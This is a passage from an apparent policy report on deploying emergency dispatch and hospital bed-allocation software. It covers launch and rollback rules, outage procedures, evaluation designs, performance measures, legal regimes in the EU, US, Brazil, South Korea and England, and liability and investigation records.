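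Delaying a launch also has drawbacks. In Spokane, Washington, the city's move to its own fire and medical dispatch system has slipped by at least three months, and EMS1's *Wash. city's fire dispatch move to its own 911 system delayed* (2026) reports that the city and county are arguing over who is to blame. If the new system is better, patients also wait longer for the improvement.

Running the old and new systems side by side lets staff compare them before they depend on the new one. Only one of them can assign beds, or they will create duplicate claims. If hospitals had to enter each request twice, and the second entry took five minutes, 4,500 requests a day would add 375 staff hours of work. Copying the data automatically avoids most of this work, but someone has to build and test the link.

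Before the switch, staff should match every open request in the old system to one in the new. If the records of 1% of 1,000 waiting patients are lost, ten people are in no queue. Comparing totals is not enough, because one duplicate can hide one missing patient. Checking a small sample can also miss a regular error. For example, a faulty formula made London's software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle, and a check of 20 random vehicles would have missed this about two times in three. Full matching requires a short freeze on changes, so it is best done at a quiet hour, with staff phoning hospitals about the most urgent patients.

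The service also needs a rule, agreed before the launch, for when to return to the old system. It might switch back if calls ring for more than a minute on average over a ten-minute period, or if the list of exception messages keeps growing for half an hour. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service kept using its new system for more than a day. Its managers were under heavy pressure to succeed, so the decision to stop should belong to someone whose reputation does not depend on the launch. Under a strict rule, a service will sometimes abandon a launch over a problem that staff could have fixed in an hour. It also has to keep the old system ready and transfer any new data back into it.

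### Working through an outage

Staff can take over from a failed allocation system only if they can see the queue, so the system should send a copy every few minutes to a computer or printer that works without the network. If 4,500 requests arrive each day and the copy is updated every ten minutes, it would be missing about 31 new requests on average just before each update. Ransomware can lock any copy that stays connected, so at least one must be offline, but extra copies of medical records also create more opportunities for theft.

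Everyone involved in manual working needs to practise it. After the 2017 outage, London Ambulance Service arranged regular refresher training for ambulance crews as well as control-room staff, and told shift managers to check the paper forms during an outage. It also kept using cards, recommended by a review of an earlier outage, that list the details every form must include. Planned maintenance can double as a rehearsal. The service decided on about five sessions every two years, enough for each of its five shifts to practise once. It considered the previous rate of five a year unsustainable.

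Rehearsing the paper method slows the service down, so managers do it when few people are calling. These rehearsals therefore do not test the method on a night as busy as the one that overwhelmed it in 2017. A simulated New Year's Eve, with actors making the calls, would do this without delaying real patients, but the service would have to pay staff to attend outside their normal shifts.

When the software restarts, it still has the records from the moment it failed, so it may offer beds that staff have since filled by phone. Minas Gerais reported 2,047 admissions a day in Core-MG's first days. At that rate, about 510 patients would get beds during a six-hour outage. The software should not assign anyone until staff have updated its records, starting with intensive care beds and patients who are still waiting.

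Each paper form should have its own number, which staff also write on the ambulance crew's record and later enter in the computer. Staff can then see whether a form is missing or whether two forms describe the same patient. London recommended this after 2017, because adding computer reference numbers afterwards had risked attaching records to the wrong call. Some staff have to keep working on paper while others enter the old forms, so a service needs more people in the hours after a restart than on a normal shift.

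## Testing, monitoring and legal responsibility

A staged launch helps only if the health service can tell at each stage whether the system works. There is little evidence on whether dispatch software works. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 developed a model from past records. None of the 11 checked calibration, for example whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk had the predicted outcome. The reviewers rated all 11 studies and the Swedish MADLAD trial at high risk of bias, and had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts.

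### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Software faults and implausible recommendations | What would have happened to patients at another hospital |
| Simulation | How different rules perform when patients compete for beds | Anything the designers left out |
| Silent testing | Errors on live, incomplete data | How staff react, and whether patients benefit |
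| Before-and-after comparison | Whether results changed after the launch | Whether the system caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system caused a difference | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

In a replay, researchers run the software on past requests and compare its choices with those staff made. Suppose it picks the same hospital as staff for 700 of 1,000 past patients and a different one for the other 300. Fifty of the 700 died, as did 30 of the 300. Nobody knows how many of those 300 would have died at the hospitals the software picked, so total deaths under the software could in principle have been anywhere from 50 to 350, compared with the 80 that occurred.

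Researchers can narrow that range by looking at similar patients whom staff did send to the other hospital. But staff may have chosen that hospital for reasons that aren't in the records. If doctors send patients who look especially ill to the university hospital, its death rate will be high even if its care is excellent. A replay also diverges from the record once the software first chooses differently from staff, because that choice changes which beds are free for the next patient.

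A simulation can follow those knock-on effects and test allocation in disasters that no trial could cover. Before trusting one, researchers should check that it reproduces the waits and refusals of a real month under the rules that applied then. They still have to guess how people would respond to new rules, such as whether hospitals would start exaggerating how ill their patients are.

Silent testing means running a system on live cases without showing or acting on its output. Unlike a replay, it exposes the software to late test results and outdated bed maps as they occur. It can also be quick. If 5% of requests are critical and the software catches about 90% of those, estimating the share it catches to within five percentage points takes about 2,800 requests, which Minas Gerais receives in less than a day. Rare faults take longer to find. The state would need about a week of requests to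 have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 10,000, and results from a quiet week in spring would be a poor guide to how the system performs in winter.

Hiding the software's output from staff during a trial also creates an ethical problem when the software flags a dying patient whom they have missed. A doctor outside the coordination centre could watch for the most serious alarms and intervene when one seems correct. The researchers should record each intervention, since it changes the outcome they are measuring.

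A before-and-after comparison is much stronger if it includes a region that does not use the system. Suppose the share of patients who die within 30 days falls from 10% to 8% in a region that introduces the system, and from 10% to 8.5% in one that does not. The system's apparent effect is then a reduction of half a percentage point, a quarter of the first region's total fall.

A trial that randomises individual patients can give misleading results when those patients compete for the same beds. Suppose software sets the priority of half the patients in a queue, and they take five beds that would have gone to patients in the other half. If each bed saves one life, deaths fall by five in one group and rise by five in the other. The trial would show a difference of ten deaths, even though the total number of deaths had not changed. MADLAD avoided this problem by randomising each set of waiting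 patients being compared as a whole.

Randomising by shift keeps patients who compete for the same beds in the same trial group, but patients admitted on Monday night still occupy beds on Tuesday morning. Longer blocks, such as fortnights, reduce this carry-over. Randomising by region captures nearly all the effects on other patients but requires a much larger trial. Patients in one region share the same hospitals, so their outcomes tend to be similar. If 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between regions, 13 regions with 1,000 patients each provide about as much information as 1,200 unrelated patients.

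A state that plans to launch the system everywhere can still test it with a stepped-wedge design, as the Houston study of stroke alerts did, by randomly choosing the order in which regions start. The main drawback is the delay for regions that start later.

### Measures that are hard to game

An average wait can improve while the sickest patients wait longer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have mild conditions and 50 are critical:

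| | Mild patients | Critical patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 hours | 5 hours | 2 h 9 min |
| After | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 h 21 min |

The average wait falls by 37% while critical patients wait 60% longer. If the service counts only patients who reach a bed, the average excludes those who die waiting. Reporting waits separately for each severity class helps, but the service should not rely on the software's own classes, because a critical patient whom the software rated as mild would be counted among the mild cases.

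Lee and colleagues recommend that future studies measure under-triage and over-triage, delays, staff workload, adverse events, survival and brain function. For an allocation system, the most useful measures are probably these:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and deterioration | Deaths within 30 days of the request, and patients who get seriously worse while waiting | Counting only deaths in the queue, as Minas Gerais may have done, can make a faster queue look safer than it is |
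| Under-triage by patient group | The rate among critical patients, by age, sex, race and referring hospital | Reviewers who can see the score may agree with it |
| Failed arrivals | Patients whose destination had no place or could not treat them | A hospital can keep such a patient for hours without reporting a failure |
| Time to definitive treatment | Time counted from the first emergency call | Leaving out patients who never get treatment shortens it |
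| Overrides | How often staff change a score, in which direction, and with what result | A low rate may mean a good score or exhausted staff |
| Unanswered requests | Requests with no reply by the deadline, by hospital and hour | An automatic reply counts as an answer |

The service has to keep measuring the model's accuracy after launch, because it can decline as protocols, vocabulary and patients change. Suppose doctors review a random sample of critical patients to see how many the software under-triaged. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, they need about 185 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 20 reviews a day, that takes nine days. If the problem affects only hospitals that send 5% of the critical patients, collecting 185 cases from those hospitals would take about six months. The reviewers should therefore sample a larger share of patients from small groups.

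### EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances or triages emergency patients. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that analyzes calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk even if it only assists the call-taker. The Copenhagen program fits this description. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department is also high-risk, but software that only transcribes calls is not.

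A system stays on the list even if a human reviews its output. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as showing rescuers where casualties are, but not if the system profiles people. Under EU data protection law, automated evaluation of a person's health is profiling, so a system that scores severity probably cannot qualify. The draft also treats linked modules as one system. In a European version of SAVE-R, the speech recognition might be exempt on its own, but not as part of a chain that grades patients and ranks hospitals.

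The draft does not settle whether allocating beds is high-risk. It excludes software that estimates patients' healing time for bed management, and the Act's list is exhaustive, so a plain bed map is probably not covered. A system like Core-MG that ranks emergency patients for intensive care is much closer to the emergency department example. The order of the queue still determines who gets urgent treatment, so a developer would have a weak argument that triage ended when the first hospital admitted the patient. Another entry on the list covers public authorities' decisions about eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, but assigning a place in a queue is not quite a decision about eligibility.

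None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The listed systems had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this in July:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as dispatch and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
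| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 |

The last date applies unless the developer significantly changes the system's design, which makes the duties begin sooner. A public ambulance service that installs listed software in November 2027 could therefore have 32 months longer to comply than one that installs it in December. This gives services a reason to launch early, although safety requires them not to.

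One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reported that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The Commission's guidelines are not final either. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

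When the duties apply, developers will have to design each system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. The health service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a regulator would have to judge whether three minutes per request is real oversight.

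### US law

In the US, some decision-support software is exempt from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings
2. work from ordinary medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
4. let the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

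The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. A version issued on 6 January 2026 removed most of that language, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). However, the FDA said it would consider how urgent the decision was and how much the software automated under the fourth condition. A professional with seconds to act may not have time to check the software's advice.

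FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced the previous version on 29 January. It is not legally binding. One of its examples is close to emergency triage. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

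A score that predicts which waiting patients will soon need intensive care would therefore probably count as a medical device. Software that reads brain scans or heart tracings clearly fails the first condition for the exemption. A program that ranks hospitals by distance and free beds is harder to classify, because it may not give medical advice. The exemption also covers only advice to health professionals, so software for dispatchers without clinical qualifications may not qualify.

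### Brazil, South Korea and England

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version classifies AI used to set priorities for emergency services as high-risk. In early 2026, the federal medical council, CFM, issued its own AI rules, under which software is a support tool and the doctor makes the final decision. CFM regulates doctors, so its rules give a patient's family little direct help against a software company.

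South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes uses in healthcare. Companies must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide human supervision and keep records. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea has separate rules on refusing patients. An amendment restricted refusals from December 2022, and the health ministry added standard guidelines in 2024. Asia Business Daily reported that it was often hard to tell on the spot whether a refusal was legitimate. The list of permitted grounds for refusal in the October 2026 law may not make this much easier.

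England has two mandatory standards for the clinical safety of health software, with or without AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. For an allocation system, the hazard log should include the possibility that a bed fills while the patient is on the way. DCB0160 is useful because a product can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another that updates its bed map less often. The main weakness of the standards is that organisations largely assess their own compliance.

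### Who answers for a wrong assignment

Suppose software recommends a hospital for the woman with the stroke and a regulating doctor approves it. The hospital cannot remove the clot, and she is left disabled. Who should answer for this depends on why it happened:

| What went wrong | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|
| Her first doctor left out a test result or did not update the request | That doctor or their hospital |
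| The receiving hospital listed a specialist who was away | The receiving hospital |
| The software misread correct information | The developer |
| Officials knew about the fault, or employed too few doctors to catch it | The health authority |
| The screen showed the problem and the regulating doctor had time to act | The regulating doctor |

Several of these can be true at once. In most legal systems, she would also have to show that the wrong assignment caused her injury. If the nearest suitable hospital was three hours away, she might have been disabled even with the right assignment.

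Minas Gerais has unusually detailed rules on these duties. The committee of state and municipal officials approved them for the old software "or a system that replaces it" (CIB-SUS/MG, 2022), so they should cover Core-MG unless the state has changed them. That is possible, since the state has replaced the 13 regional centres they describe.

Under these rules, the bedside doctor must update a request whenever the patient's condition changes, and may not enter slanted or false information. The regulating doctor decides how severe the case is, what priority it gets and where the patient goes. The rules do not mention automated scores, but their wording supports a regulating doctor who overrides one. If the bed map shows a free bed and the hospital does not reply in time, the regulating doctor can send the patient without confirmation. When the public system has no bed, the regulating doctor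 or a coordinator can buy one in a private hospital.

A regulating doctor who leaves a dying patient in the queue may have to explain why they did not use their power to buy a bed. The rules protect regulating doctors from liability for bedside care but not for their own decisions.

The state manages the software. The receiving hospital must keep its bed map accurate and give reasons for any refusal. Its technical director must report when doctors are temporarily absent, but the hospital must still provide cover.

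In Brazil, a patient's family would usually sue the public body. The constitution makes public bodies liable for harm that their staff cause, even without proof of fault, and lets them recover the compensation from an employee who was at fault. The family therefore does not first have to prove whether the doctor or the software made the mistake.

Suing developers is about to become easier in the EU. New product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But a wrong recommendation is not necessarily a defect, since even a good model makes mistakes.

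### Should the reviewer be liable?

The main argument for holding the reviewer liable is that they have the last chance to stop a wrong assignment. A doctor who might have to defend an approval has a reason to read the file. Liability also discourages doctors from using the software as an excuse, and gives the family a person who can explain the decision. Doctors already answer for decisions they base on an obviously faulty laboratory result.

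One argument against holding the reviewing doctor liable for wrong scores is workload. Assuming 30 doctors are on duty, each has 9.6 minutes per request and reviews 75 requests in a 12-hour shift. If 10% of the scores are wrong and a careful doctor catches 60% of those errors, the doctor misses an average of three per shift. Holding the doctor liable for these would penalise even careful reviewers. It would also give the authority less reason to hire more doctors and the developer less reason to fix the score.

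Legal liability can make doctors' reviews of automated allocations worse. Doctors may already avoid overriding a score for fear of blame. The threat of a lawsuit could make them agree with the score more often, or send every uncertain case to the largest hospital.

On balance, each party should be liable for what it controls. A reviewer should answer for ignoring a clear warning that they had the time and power to act on. The authority should answer for workload, training and known faults, and it should have to prove that the reviewer had enough time. Otherwise it could promise the public that a doctor checks every case and then blame the doctor when that turns out to be unrealistic.

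### Records an investigation needs

Investigators cannot assign responsibility unless they can reconstruct what each person knew at the time. For each request, they need:

- every version of the form, with the time of each change and who made it
- the score, the values behind it and how the software filled any gaps
- the version of the software and its settings
- the rest of the queue at that moment, with names removed
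- the bed map as it appeared on the screen, and when each hospital last updated it
- every message to a hospital, when someone opened it and how they replied
- who reviewed the case, how long the file was open and how many other cases they had
- any override, refusal or outage, with the reason
- when the patient arrived and received treatment, and what happened to them.

The rest of the queue is easy to leave out of the records, but an investigator would need it to settle a dispute like the one over Rebeca Molina's score. The software should save these records automatically, because staff who fill in a log after a death may remember events in their own favour. The company that supplied the software should not hold the only copy.

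The patient's outcome is often recorded in a different database. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service has proposed linking the fire agency's ambulance logs, the national emergency system and health insurance claims, Asia Business Daily reported. The proposal was meant to help choose hospitals, but the linked data could also show what happened to patients after a hospital refused them.

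Keeping so much medical data for years increases the damage that a leak or a ransomware attack could do. But the EU's six-month minimum for logs is too short when an inquest or lawsuit may begin a year after the death. A service could delete most routine logs on schedule and keep those for deaths, failed arrivals and complaints until any case is over. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary requests, so that investigators can tell whether a mistake was unusual.
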